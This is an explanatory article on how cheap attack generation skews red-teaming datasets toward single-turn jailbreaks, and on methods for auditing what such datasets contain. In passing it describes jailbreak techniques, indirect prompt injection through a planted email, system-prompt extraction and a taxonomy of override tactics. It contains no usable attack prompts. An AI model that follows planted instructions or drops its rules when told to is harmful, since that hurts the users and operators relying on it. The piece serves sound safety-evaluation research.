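# How the ease of generating attacks skews the makeup of red-teaming datasets

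## How red-teaming datasets are made and why cheap attacks fill them

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its faults before someone hostile does. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the fault is usually a harmful or forbidden response. A red-teaming dataset is a collection of attacks, or of harmful requests to turn into attacks, that developers and researchers use to test or train such a system. Storing the attacks lets a developer run the same test on each new version of a model and compare the results with those of a rival's model.

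Red-teaming datasets are used more often for testing models than for training them. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets on language-model safety, a category that also includes tests for social bias, and found that 112 were used only for evaluation. In an example of training, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from paid crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies at each step of a conversation. The researchers trained a second model on those choices to score replies for harm, then used the scores to make the chatbot safer.

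### Goals, techniques and the attack success rate

An attack combines a goal with a technique. If someone wants an airline's chatbot to write a rude poem about the airline, the poem is the goal, and possible techniques include asking for it outright, presenting it as a line in a play and asking in a rare language. A seed prompt is the plain harmful request before anyone applies a technique to it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a technique as a transformation that turns a seed prompt into a new prompt, with the unaltered request as the special case in which the transformation does nothing. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, make the same distinction for MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks. They call the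 kind of harm a "hazard" and the means of causing it an "attack", and they treat the two as independent because one technique can be used for many hazards and many techniques can be used for one hazard.

A dataset can cover many harmful topics but few attack methods. A collection with seed prompts on weapons, fraud, privacy and self-harm may look comprehensive even if every item in it is a single message built on the same few tricks.

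The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test items on which a judge decides the attack achieved its goal. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, a system L receives a transformed prompt and returns a response R, and the judge J takes R and the seed prompt P and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate is the average of these values, so a lower rate means a more robust system. The judge may be a person, a program that searches the response for certain words, or another language model. An overall score is this rate computed over every item in the dataset, whatever its type.

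Attacks also differ in how the exchange is structured. In a single-turn attack, the user sends one message, such as a request for the poem as a line in a play, and the attack succeeds or fails on the reply. In a multi-turn attack, the user spreads the attempt over several messages and usually adapts each one to the system's last reply, perhaps chatting about flight delays before steering toward the poem. An agentic attack targets a system that uses tools, such as an assistant with access to someone's email and calendar, to make it take a harmful action or follow planted instructions. For example, an outsider might send an email containing instructions for the assistant to decline all of tomorrow's meetings. Researchers call planting instructions this way indirect prompt injection. In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to get a system to reveal a secret, produce forbidden content, or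 disclose the hidden system prompt in which the operator sets the chatbot's rules. These classes overlap, since an extraction attempt can take one or more messages and can target an agent or a chatbot.

### Where attacks come from and what they cost

An attack's collection requirements are the money, labour and computing needed to obtain one usable, checked item. Some papers give prices, others give only working time, and many give neither. The published figures still support a rough ordering of attacks by these requirements.

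Scraping is one of the cheaper ways to collect attacks, because other people have already written them. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and older datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, mostly by using tags that users had attached to their own posts. A script extracted the text, two of the researchers reviewed what it found on Reddit, and three people checked a sample of 400. The team then built a test set of 107,250 samples. There seems to be no published price for a scraped attack. The main expense is checking, and the researchers paid nothing to the 803 accounts that had shared jailbreaks.

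Templates cost little more. A template is a fixed text with slots, and each request inserted into it produces a new attack, so 50 templates and 200 seed prompts make 10,000 items. HolisticBias, a test for social bias that Röttger and colleagues describe, expands 26 sentence templates and about 600 descriptive terms into 459,800 test cases. There is no price per item for templates either, but after the first few hours of writing, almost all the cost of another item comes from running it and judging the reply.

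A language model can also write attacks easily, but getting attacks that work takes more effort. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, had a model write attack prompts in batches of 20 until they had 100 for each of 45 sets of instructions. The prompts failed when sent unchanged, so the team added an automated procedure that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target's replies. Such refinement can take many queries. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, one well-known method that searches for an effective string of characters takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

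In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025), one automated run against one goal, with at most four turns of conversation, cost between $0.30 and $1.20, including judging. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on evaluating multi-turn attacks, calculates the cost per success by dividing the average cost of an attempt by the success rate. If one run in four succeeds, each success costs $1.20 to $4.80. For a dataset whose makers keep only part of what they collect, dividing by the share of attempts that pass their checks gives the cost per example kept.

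In public contests, volunteers search for attacks and compete for prizes. An early contest, HackAPrompt, offered $37,500 (*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, 2023). The best-documented contest targeted AI agents and ran for a month in spring 2025 on a platform of the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a prize pool of $171,800, almost 2,000 participants, about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes, from which the organisers selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark. The prize money works out to about 10 cents per attempt, $2.77 per success and $37 per selected attack.

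Those figures understate the cost because they leave out the platform, the computing, the 44 scenarios that the organisers built by hand, and the government experts who ruled on appeals. They also leave out most of the participants' labour, since the prize pool came to about $86 per person for up to a month's work. Volunteers evidently find this worth doing, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of a later Gray Swan contest on planted instructions between the end of 2025 and August 2026.

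The traditional method is to pay people to hold conversations, and the price depends heavily on whom one hires. Ganguli and colleagues paid $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, or $1.50 to $1.90 each, and $20 an hour on Upwork. Most conversations lasted one to four turns.

Experienced attackers take longer and need more checking. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave each attacker up to 30 minutes per goal. A successful attack took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and three attackers and two reviewers could work on a single goal. For questions about hazardous biology, the team lifted the time limit and stopped after 240 hours of work on 43 questions, or more than five and a half hours per question. Li and colleagues call human red teaming "orders of magnitude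 more costly" than automated attacks but give no dollar figure.

Two smaller exercises show roughly how long less experienced people take. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants in 45-minute sessions made 82 attempts, averaging 6.7 turns each. That is about 11 minutes per attempt and, with 52 clear successes, 17 minutes per success, close to the slower end of the experts' range. The participants rated the effort at 8.4 on average in a standard workload questionnaire, so fatigue may limit how far such sessions can scale. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) drew its conversations from 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome, who had two hours each. That adds up to 96 hours, although students on a course may cost the researcher little. Across the wider literature, Feffer and colleagues found time limits ranging from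 thirty minutes to two weeks per exercise.

Agent environments are probably the most laborious source, because the attack text is only a small part of each item. The tester also needs a working imitation of an inbox, a shop or a file system, an ordinary task for the agent, a place where an outsider could plant text, and a program that checks whether the harmful action took place. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much checking this can involve, although it is a safety test with no attacker. Each of its 268 cases gives an agent a task that needs a resource another program is already using. Each case has its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and grading programs, and had to pass four checks on whether the conflict was real and four more on whether a complete run worked, with up to five rounds of repair.

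Dollar prices for hand-built environments are hard to find, but the small sizes of the finished benchmarks suggest that they are expensive to build. *ShellBench* (2026) lists 97 tasks in AgentDojo (a widely used test of planted instructions), 150 in OS-Harm, 356 in OpenAgentSafety and 375 in ST-WebAgentBench. Some teams reduce the expense by reusing existing environments. *AgentLAB* (2026) took complete environments from three earlier projects and sampled simpler ones from a fourth, but still validated every scenario by hand.

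Building test environments may be getting less laborious. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang et al., 2026) argues that covering new domains takes a lot of work with manual and borrowed environments, and its team had language models write the environments, tasks, attacks and checking programs instead. This removed much of the human labour, but the yield was still modest. Automated inspection left 191 valid environments, and only 88 of these had a place where planted text would reach the agent as it worked. The team reserved 60 of the 88 for training, so the published test contains 28 environments and 87 tasks.

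### What a fixed budget yields

Suppose that a team wants several classes of attack in one dataset. Each class is a stratum (plural strata), and the share of the items that falls in each stratum is the dataset mix. If stratum k receives a budget b_k, and each usable item in it costs c_k, the number of items is

n_k = b_k / c_k

and the stratum's share of the dataset is n_k divided by the total number of items. When every stratum receives the same amount of money, the budgets cancel out of that share and only the unit costs remain. A stratum whose items cost a hundred times as much gets a hundredth as many of them, and a larger grant leaves the proportions where they were.

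A $10,000 budget might be split equally among three types of attack, at illustrative prices of $1 for a single-turn attack, $25 for a multi-turn attack and $100 for an agentic one.

| Stratum | Budget | Cost per item | Items | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | $3,333 | $1 | 3,333 | 95.2% |
| Multi-turn | $3,333 | $25 | 133 | 3.8% |
| Agentic | $3,333 | $100 | 33 | 1.0% |

The team in this example splits its budget equally among the three classes, and the resulting dataset is 95% single-turn even though nobody prefers single-turn attacks. Buying equal numbers instead would give about 79 items of each class, 237 in all, with nearly four fifths of the money going to agentic attacks. Extraction attacks have no row of their own because their cost depends on their form, so an attempt in one message costs about as much as any other single-message attack.

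The $25 price for a multi-turn attack is a guess at what expert work costs. At the $20 an hour that Ganguli and colleagues paid on Upwork, it covers an hour and a quarter, enough for one successful conversation of about 15 minutes, some failed ones and a reviewer, though experienced attackers presumably charge more. If software or crowdworkers produce the multi-turn attacks instead, the single-turn share falls to 54% at $1.20, the top of the automated range for a single run, and to 65% at $1.90, the top of the Mechanical Turk range. The agentic price matters much less, since replacing $100 with the contest's $37 lowers the single-turn share only to 94%.

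So the size of the skew depends largely on what counts as an acceptable conversation. A dataset maker can collect far more conversations by accepting four automated turns than by requiring a skilled person who adapts to the system's replies. The $1 figure for single-turn attacks is also uncertain. It is probably too high for attacks made from a template, and a lower figure would make the skew worse.

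The formula is weak for agentic attacks because it assigns every item the same cost. An environment has a large fixed cost F, and each attack inside it adds a small cost v. With m attacks per environment, the average cost per item is F/m + v, which falls as m rises. The cheapest way to enlarge an agentic stratum is therefore to add more attacks to existing environments. The contest benchmark holds 4,700 attacks in 44 scenarios, an average of more than 100 each, and Mou and colleagues run six stock phrasings of the planted instruction on each of their 87 tasks. An agentic stratum may thus contain many attacks but few distinct situations.

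The equal split is also an assumption. Published papers give little information about how dataset makers divide their money, and a team that never planned for conversations or agents would produce a more lopsided mix than the one in the table.

### Pressures besides the price

Payment by the piece has the most direct evidence behind it. Ganguli and colleagues asked for open-ended conversations of about four turns, but they paid per set of five conversations, so workers who finished sooner earned more per hour. Some workers wrote a template with two slots and ran through values for each, "without careful consideration" of whether the attacks were useful. The researchers attribute this to the workers' incentive to maximise earnings. They do not count how many of the 38,961 attacks were made this way, so this shows that the incentive influenced the dataset but not how large its effect was. Template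 attacks can therefore end up in a dataset even when its makers paid for open-ended conversations.

Reuse of older datasets is also well documented. Röttger and colleagues found that more than half of the safety datasets published in 2024 drew at least partly on earlier ones. Nasr and colleagues describe testing new defences on a fixed set of known attacks as common practice, and they link it to how slow and expensive strong automated attacks and large-scale human testing are. We can infer that copying preserves an old imbalance, because a copied single-turn prompt is still a single-turn prompt. But reuse can also reduce the imbalance, as in *AgentLAB*, where borrowed environments made agentic attacks easier to produce.

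Publicity may also affect which attacks are collected. Maple and colleagues state that well-known styles, such as asking the model to play a character, tend to dominate informal collections, while less visible techniques remain scarce. They cite earlier surveys for this and give no count of their own. The way jailbreaks are shared may help explain the pattern. When Shen and colleagues scraped jailbreaks, they could find only what people had chosen to share, and from September 2023 websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreaks they found. A self-contained message is easy to post on such a site and easy for the next person to paste. A conversation that depended on a particular model's answers is harder to share and reuse, which would favour single-turn attacks, but nobody appears to have measured this.

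At least one important benchmark explicitly limits its scope in favor of attacks that are easy to reproduce. Maple and colleagues leave out multi-turn attacks because these depend on the state of the conversation and on an attacker who adapts, which makes it harder to assign each attack to one category and to repeat the test under controlled conditions. They also leave out instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. They state both exclusions openly and intend to extend the scope later. Their reasons are good, since a test that gives a different answer each time is of little use to an auditor. Still, the exclusions mean that the dataset contains no multi-turn or agentic attacks, whatever the budget.

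By contrast, Feffer and colleagues excluded fixed single-turn templates from their review of red-teaming exercises, which they limited to work in which people or AI agents carry out the attacks. Of the 228 works that remained, 190 described automated approaches and 38 described manual ones, so only a small part of the published work relies on people. The count does not show that most attacks are single-turn, because automation can produce conversations as well as single messages.

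The role of automatic judging is mostly inferred. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge receives one response and one seed prompt, which fits a single-turn attack exactly. For a conversation, somebody must first decide whether to judge the last reply, the worst reply or the whole exchange. Ganguli and colleagues scored every reply and kept the most harmful score. When they asked people to rate the success of whole conversations, agreement was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no. They did not measure agreement on single messages for comparison, so these figures cannot show that conversations are harder to judge. The closest documented support is the remark by Maple and colleagues about categories, but it concerns sorting attacks, not judging whether they worked.

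However strong this pressure is, it should affect conversational items more than agentic ones. In the test that Mou and colleagues built, a program inspects the final state of the environment to see whether the planted instruction took effect, so no model has to judge the wording. Writing that program is part of why agentic items take so much work to build, but once it exists, the check is quick and repeatable.

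## How to measure what a dataset contains

Incentives and the ease of generating some attacks make a skewed dataset likely, but showing that a particular dataset is skewed requires counting what it contains. There seems to be no standard procedure for attack datasets, though audits of related material provide most of the steps. The auditor first decides what counts as one item, then traces each item to its source, labels the items, checks that the labellers agree, groups near-duplicates and tabulates the counts by category. The order matters because an early mistake affects every later percentage.

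### Choosing the unit of count

An auditor can count messages, conversations, goals or techniques, and the mix of attacks depends on which unit is counted. For example, an invented dataset might contain 600 single-turn attacks and 100 multi-turn conversations. The single-turn attacks, each counted as a conversation with one user message, were made by inserting 40 seed prompts into each of 15 templates, which use three techniques in total. The multi-turn conversations have five user messages each, and together they pursue 80 other goals and use five other techniques.

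| Unit | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Agentic | Single-turn share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 600 | 500 | 0 | 55% |
| Conversations | 600 | 100 | 0 | 86% |
| Goals | 40 | 80 | 0 | 33% |
| Techniques | 3 | 5 | 0 | 38% |

The conversation is the right unit for judging an overall score, because the judge gives one verdict per attack and each verdict has equal weight in the average. Counts of goals and techniques show how broad a stratum is. Counting messages as attacks is a mistake, and it makes the dataset look more balanced than the score computed from it. The experienced attackers who had up to 30 minutes per goal produced 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, so counting prompts would make that stratum look more than five times as large. An agentic stratum needs a count of environments as well as attacks, for the same reason that a template stratum needs a count of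 templates.

The closest worked example of such an audit is *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026), which covers safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French. Its unit is the "language slice", meaning one language within one dataset, because a single overall figure for a collection can hide poor Hausa data behind careful French data. The audit covers 25 slices from 21 resources. Only 20 of those resources count as datasets, because the other one only retranslated and retested an existing set of prompts. The paper reports slices and datasets separately to avoid confusing the two. An auditor of attacks can likewise inspect and describe each stratum separately.

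### Tracing items to their sources

Onuoha and colleagues check each claim about a dataset against the paper's methods section and detailed tables, then the repository or its description page, and finally the released files. Where these disagree, they trust the paper on how the dataset was made and the files on what is available. Checking the files revealed problems the first two checks would have missed. One paper describes 986 Hausa items, but its public release contains 300. Another project's repository lists 17,150 labelled tweets in a directory that does not exist.

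Tracing also prevents double-counting. One Swahili resource contains 101,014 labelled items, all drawn from three earlier collections already in the audit. Counting them as new would have roughly quadrupled the apparent amount of Swahili data. The auditors count a merged dataset once and record where its items came from, so that nobody counts them again under their original names.

Attack datasets have the same problem. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) describes AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, and HarmBench, a widely used test of automated red teaming, as seed data for later collections such as StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. Pooling these collections may therefore produce several copies of the same request under different names. The source label should give an item's earliest known origin, since the last dataset to include it may be several copies removed from that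 origin. Passing tests on two related datasets is also weaker evidence than passing two independent tests.

### Labelling the items

Each item needs labels for at least the number of user turns, whether the target uses tools, the technique, the goal, and how the item was produced. The number of turns and tool use can usually be read from the file. Goals are harder to label because datasets categorize harm differently. Onuoha and colleagues found at least ten schemes that did not match one another. They copied each dataset's category word for word before mapping it to a common list, so readers who disagree with the mapping can redo it. Extraction can be one of the values of the goal label, so that an attempt to get a hidden system prompt through a long conversation still counts as multi-turn.

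The same technique often goes by several names. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers. After they merged aliases and variant spellings, 2,521 distinct attacks remained. One well-known method, GCG, appeared under 29 names. An audit that counts technique names without merging them will therefore overstate variety, probably most for the most popular techniques.

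The method of production is the label most directly related to the effort of collecting an attack. Useful values would be scraped, filled from a template, written by a language model, found by automated search, submitted to a contest, and written by a paid crowdworker or an expert. Iyer and colleagues keep this separate from the attack type. They list GCG, a procedure that searches for effective strings of characters, among 77 methods of generating attacks, and classify the strings it produces by how they get past a defence.

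Without that separation, a label can hide how an item was made. "Written by a person" might mean that somebody spent twenty minutes on one conversation, or wrote one template from which a script produced a thousand attacks. The Anthropic crowdworkers who filled in two-slot templates would get the same label as people who wrote open-ended conversations. Onuoha and colleagues found comparable cases in their own field. Descriptions of two datasets implied that native speakers had written the items, but according to the methods sections, the items began in English and were machine-translated. In a third dataset, experts had written only the English starting material.

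### The Jailbreak 0.7 taxonomy

Jailbreak 0.7, a taxonomy that Maple and colleagues published in February 2026, was designed for test sets and can supply the technique label. MLCommons presented it as groundwork rather than a benchmark release. The taxonomy sorts single-turn attacks by how the prompt gets past a model's safeguards, regardless of the harm the attacker is after. It has four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves, which are the most specific classes.

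| Family | How the prompt works | Main contrast within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the spelling or wording of a request and keeps its meaning | Hand edits to one prompt, or changes designed for reuse |
| Encoding Abuse | Disguises the request through its encoding or format | Character-level tricks, or structured wrappers |
| Overt Carriers | Openly tells the model to drop its rules or gives it a part to play | Direct override, or role-play and templates |
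| Composition & Ordering | Relies on how the parts of one message fit together | Surrounding context, or assembly from fragments |

The contrasts give two classes per family, which matches the total of eight categories. The leaves are more specific, and those under perturbation, for example, cover small character edits, local rewording, trigger phrases found by automated search, and paraphrases meant to work across many prompts.

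Every attack goes in exactly one leaf of the taxonomy, chosen by its dominant mechanism. For example, a request for a rude poem about an airline, framed as a line in a play, belongs under role-play. The rule makes the shares add up to 100% and is meant to lead independent labellers to the same answer. It works less well for attacks that combine mechanisms. If the request for the play is also written in a strange encoding, a labeller has to decide whether the role-play or the encoding is dominant. If neither clearly is, the attack stays unclassified until a later version of the taxonomy. A dataset with many combined attacks will therefore have either a large unclassified remainder or many doubtful labels.

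The taxonomy does not replace the production label either. It separates hand edits from automated ones within Perturbation, but it puts a scene that somebody wrote once in the same role-play category as a thousand copies of that scene with different requests inserted.

The taxonomy is partly a response to the worry that widely publicised attack styles crowd out others, such as encoding tricks and rewording. Maple and colleagues add that this skew makes a better score hard to interpret, because the system may have improved or the set of attacks may have changed.

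The published taxonomy gives a prevalence value for each mechanism. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) states that these values show how well represented each mechanism is in the papers, code repositories and practitioner reports used to build the taxonomy. The values therefore measure what people have written about, which may differ a good deal from what a given dataset contains or what attackers do, so they would make a poor target for a dataset's mix of mechanisms.

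Jailbreak 0.7 does not cover multi-turn attacks, planted instructions or attacks that rely on switching languages, so an auditor of a mixed dataset also needs other schemes. *Guarding the Guardrails* offers one for conversations, with seven families that include impersonation, persuasion and cognitive overload, and applies it to 1,364 Italian multi-turn dialogues. The two schemes' families do not match, so reporting technique shares within each stratum is safer than combining them in one list.

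### Checking that labellers agree

At least two people should label a sample independently. The share of items on which they agree is a poor measure when one class is very common. Suppose that 95% of a dataset is single-turn and two careless labellers each call 95% of items single-turn at random. They will agree 90.5% of the time, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

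Kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement between two labellers and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. If the labellers agree on 95% of the items but would agree on 90.5% by chance, kappa is only 0.47. In a skewed dataset, high agreement may therefore be weak evidence that the labels are reliable for the rare strata.

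Agreement between labellers tends to fall as the classes get finer. In the work by Iyer and colleagues, two people sorted the same 115 attacks into 24 classes, each combining a target and a technique, and agreed on 86.1%. On the much finer taxonomy of 507 leaves, kappa was 0.70. When a second language model relabelled 200 attacks, it agreed with the first on the target in 94.5%, but on target and technique together in only 80.5%. These labels were applied to attacks as described in papers, and raw dataset items may be harder or easier to sort. Still, it seems reasonable to trust a dataset's measured share of agentic attacks more than its share of a particular kind of rewording.

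Researchers should also report annotator agreement separately for each stratum. Onuoha and colleagues accept an agreement figure only if it is for the specific language, and just six of their 25 slices had one, ranging from 0.13 to 0.75. They reject averages over a whole collection and also agreement between a person and a model judge, which measures something else. Their own severity ratings came from one annotator per slice, which they list as a limitation.

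In an attack dataset, rare types of attack need extra labelled items, because a random sample may contain too few of them to check. If agentic attacks make up 1% of the dataset, a random sample of 100 items will contain about one.

### Finding near-duplicates

Exact matching finds only perfect copies. To find reworded copies, an auditor scores the similarity of each pair of texts and treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates. One simple score is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. "Write a rude poem about the airline" and "Write a rude poem about this airline" share six words out of eight, for a similarity of 0.75. "Compose an insulting verse on the carrier" shares one word out of thirteen with the first request and scores 0.08, although the goal is the same. Scores based on embeddings,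 which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, can catch such paraphrases, but they may also be high for requests that share only a topic.

Templates cause the opposite error, making different requests look alike. If two attacks share a template of 200 distinct words and each adds eight words of its own, their similarity is 200/216, or 0.93, even if one asks for a poem and the other for a password. It is better to compare seed prompts only with seed prompts and templates only with templates, and to record the two sets of groups separately.

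The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 134,940 in a dataset of 520 items to more than 900 million in one of 43,000. MinHash reduces the work by turning each text into a short list of numbers. The proportion of numbers that match between two lists estimates the Jaccard similarity of the texts. Locality-sensitive hashing then sorts the lists into buckets, and the program compares only texts that share a bucket. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) used this combination to remove near-duplicates from a pool of seven public sources, including HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. About 43,000 prompts remained after this and other filtering. Removing duplicates makes sense for a team building a new pool, but an auditor should keep them and mark their groups, because the group sizes are part of the finding.

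Golchin and Wetter published such an audit in February 2026. They compared every pair of items within AdvBench and within HarmBench, using similarity thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99. They counted an item as unique if its similarity to every other item was below the threshold. Otherwise, they put it in a group that they treated as a single data point. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench items were near-identical to another item in the dataset, and at 0.99, over 11% still were.

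Requests of one kind are naturally somewhat similar, so Golchin and Wetter ran the same test on samples of equal size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of its mathematics sample. Not every well-known safety dataset contains this much duplication. In HarmBench, 16% of items had a near-duplicate at the same threshold, compared with 3.5% of its mathematics sample.

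Golchin and Wetter call the comparison lenient, since nobody expects ordinary mathematics problems to be unusual or carefully disguised. But it may be harsh in one respect, because AdvBench requests are short, similarly structured instructions, whereas mathematics problems are usually small stories with their own names and quantities. This difference alone could make the problems less similar to each other. The result at 0.99 does not depend on the comparison and is striking for a list of 520 requests.

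Less than 45% of the list is surplus, because each group of similar requests still contributes one distinct request. If the roughly 234 items in these groups all came in pairs, about 403 distinct requests would remain, and larger groups would leave fewer. At a threshold of 0.85, the same reasoning gives at most about 290. Because the result depends so much on the threshold, an audit should report results at several thresholds. It should also name the similarity measure, since 0.85 on one measure may mean a quite different degree of similarity on another.

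Golchin and Wetter also found that the wording of the requests, not only their goals, strongly affects the success rates measured with these datasets.

### What duplicates do to precision

If a system refuses one request, it will probably refuse a near-copy too, so the second result adds little information. Suppose that n items fall into groups of m, and that results within a group have correlation r. The correlation is 0 if one result says nothing about the others, and 1 if all results in a group always agree. Let σ² be the variance of a single result. The total for one group then has variance

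mσ²(1 + (m − 1)r)

There are n/m independent groups, so the success rate over the whole dataset has variance

(σ²/n)(1 + (m − 1)r)

A dataset of n_eff independent items would have variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from each household. With 520 items, m = 5 and r = 0.8, the denominator is 4.2 and n_eff is about 124. These values of m and r are illustrative, not measured from AdvBench. At a measured attack success rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points with 520 independent items, and about 7 points with 124. A five-point difference between two systems might therefore look clear before the correction but not after it.

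The correlation r describes test results, not the text similarity measured in the previous step. Two prompts can be 95% alike and still get different answers, because models sometimes react to a small change in wording. An auditor therefore has to estimate r from test results, and it may vary between systems. The formula also assumes groups of equal size. When sizes differ, the auditor should replace m with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n, which gives large groups more influence. For example, a group of nine and a single item have an average size of five, but the formula should use (9² + 1²)/10 = 8.2.

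Attack prompts made from the same seed prompt also form a group, even when the final texts look nothing alike. The benchmark by Maple, Yucel and colleagues has 24 seeds for each kind of harm and reuses them across its attacks, eleven of which count towards the results. If every seed went through all eleven, each kind of harm would have 264 attack prompts, and the effective number would lie between 24 and 264, depending on r. The researchers mention the small number of seeds among the limitations when explaining why they withhold each system's results for individual harms.

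The correction affects only precision. If a dataset contains forty near-copies of the same request, that request counts too heavily in the score, and a wider margin of error does not change that. Weighting the prompts can fix this, though it also reduces the effective sample size.

### Tabulating the strata

The final table should have a row for every stratum that readers might expect the dataset to contain, including those with no items. Useful columns are the number of attacks, the number of groups left after merging near-duplicates, the number of distinct goals, how the attacks were produced, and the agreement between labellers. Without the agentic row, the invented dataset of 700 attacks would look like a complete collection of two kinds of attack. With the row of zeros, readers can see that the success rate against agents is unknown rather than zero.

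A grid of attack types can show which attacks benchmarks leave untested. Iyer and colleagues cross four targets (getting round safety training, hijacking tools, stealing information and disrupting the service) with six kinds of technique to make a grid of 24 cells. When they place six public benchmarks in it, at least 18 cells remain untested. HarmBench covers only attacks on safety training. The two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover only planted instructions that hijack tools or steal information. None of the six tests service disruption, although the literature describes such attacks. A cell counts as covered if a benchmark tests anything in it, so the grid measures breadth but not the number of items in each benchmark.

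An empty cell can also come from the labelling rules. In the taxonomy of Iyer and colleagues, the cell for stealing information through planted instructions contains no attacks, yet their audit lists two benchmarks that test this. The cell is probably empty because each attack gets only one target, and an attack that misuses an email tool to leak a document counts as hijacking. Before reporting a gap, an auditor should check the neighbouring cells for items that could have gone in the empty one.

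Comparing the number of attacks in a dataset with the number of leaves in its taxonomy can reveal gaps that a summary omits. The MLCommons v1.0 benchmark implements twelve attacks, each belonging to one of the seventeen leaves of the Jailbreak 0.7 taxonomy. At least five leaves must therefore be empty, even though the benchmark covers all eight of the taxonomy's categories.

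## What published attack datasets contain

Published collections show part of the predicted skew toward attacks that are easy to generate. The large collections that programs or language models produced are single-turn, but two of the largest collections of human attacks consist of conversations and attacks on agents. The apparent size of the skew also depends on whether one counts datasets or individual attacks.

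### Safety datasets up to December 2024

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets, but their review stops in December 2024. Researchers built 26 of the datasets (18.1%) from templates, and 16 of those 26 test for social bias. Of the 111 datasets that don't test for social bias, only 10 (9%) used templates. Language models wrote every prompt in 21 of the 102 datasets released since the start of 2023 (20.6%). People, mostly the researchers who published the datasets, wrote 70 of the 144 by hand.

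The share of new datasets that took material from older ones rose from 23.3% in 2023 (10 of 43) to 57.6% in 2024 (34 of 59). Ten of the 34 datasets from 2024 consisted entirely of old material.

By this count, low-effort methods were common but not dominant, since more datasets were hand-written than came from templates or language models. Writing prompts by hand can also take little effort. The smallest dataset in the review has 40 hand-written prompts, which probably took far less time to produce than one working agent environment would. The review also covers much more than attacks. Röttger and colleagues found only 13 datasets since August 2023 that were designed to get unsafe answers from models trained to refuse.

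Counting datasets gives a list of 40 prompts the same weight as the largest dataset in the review, which has 21.5 million multiple-choice questions that a program made from a survey of people's values. The 42 datasets in the review with at most 1,000 entries contain at most 42,000 entries in total, and the template-based bias test HolisticBias alone has nearly eleven times that many. Röttger and colleagues note that datasets with at least 100,000 entries often come from templates or language models, so counting items instead of datasets would give these methods a much larger share.

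The number of datasets shows what researchers choose to build, while the number of items determines the overall score when datasets are pooled. Neither count gives the share of single-turn attacks, because the review sorts datasets by format, and a chat-style prompt can be one message or part of a conversation. Of the datasets, 88 contain chat-style prompts, 24 contain multiple-choice questions and 9 contain texts to complete.

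### Comparing individual collections

Some collections contain goals but no finished attacks. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful goals, written by hand using the usage policies of four AI companies as a guide. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of background and 110 come with an image. Whoever runs the test chooses the attack method, and the paper compares 18 automated methods.

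In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) list 100 harmful goals. Of these, 55 are new, 18 come from AdvBench, and 27 come from HarmBench and a related competition. They checked that every goal was unique because many existing datasets contained duplicates. They also added 100 harmless requests on the same topics to detect models that refuse too much.

Other collections contain finished attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a training dataset in which language models rewrote plain harmful requests as jailbreaks. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) gathered the attacks in *Tensor Trust* from players of an online game. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues released the most recent bulk collection in the table below, with 114,000 attacks, in May 2026.

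| Collection | Year | Items | Unit of count | Form | How the items were made | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team conversations | 2022 | 38,961 | Conversation | Mostly one to four turns | Paid crowdworkers | Ganguli and colleagues |
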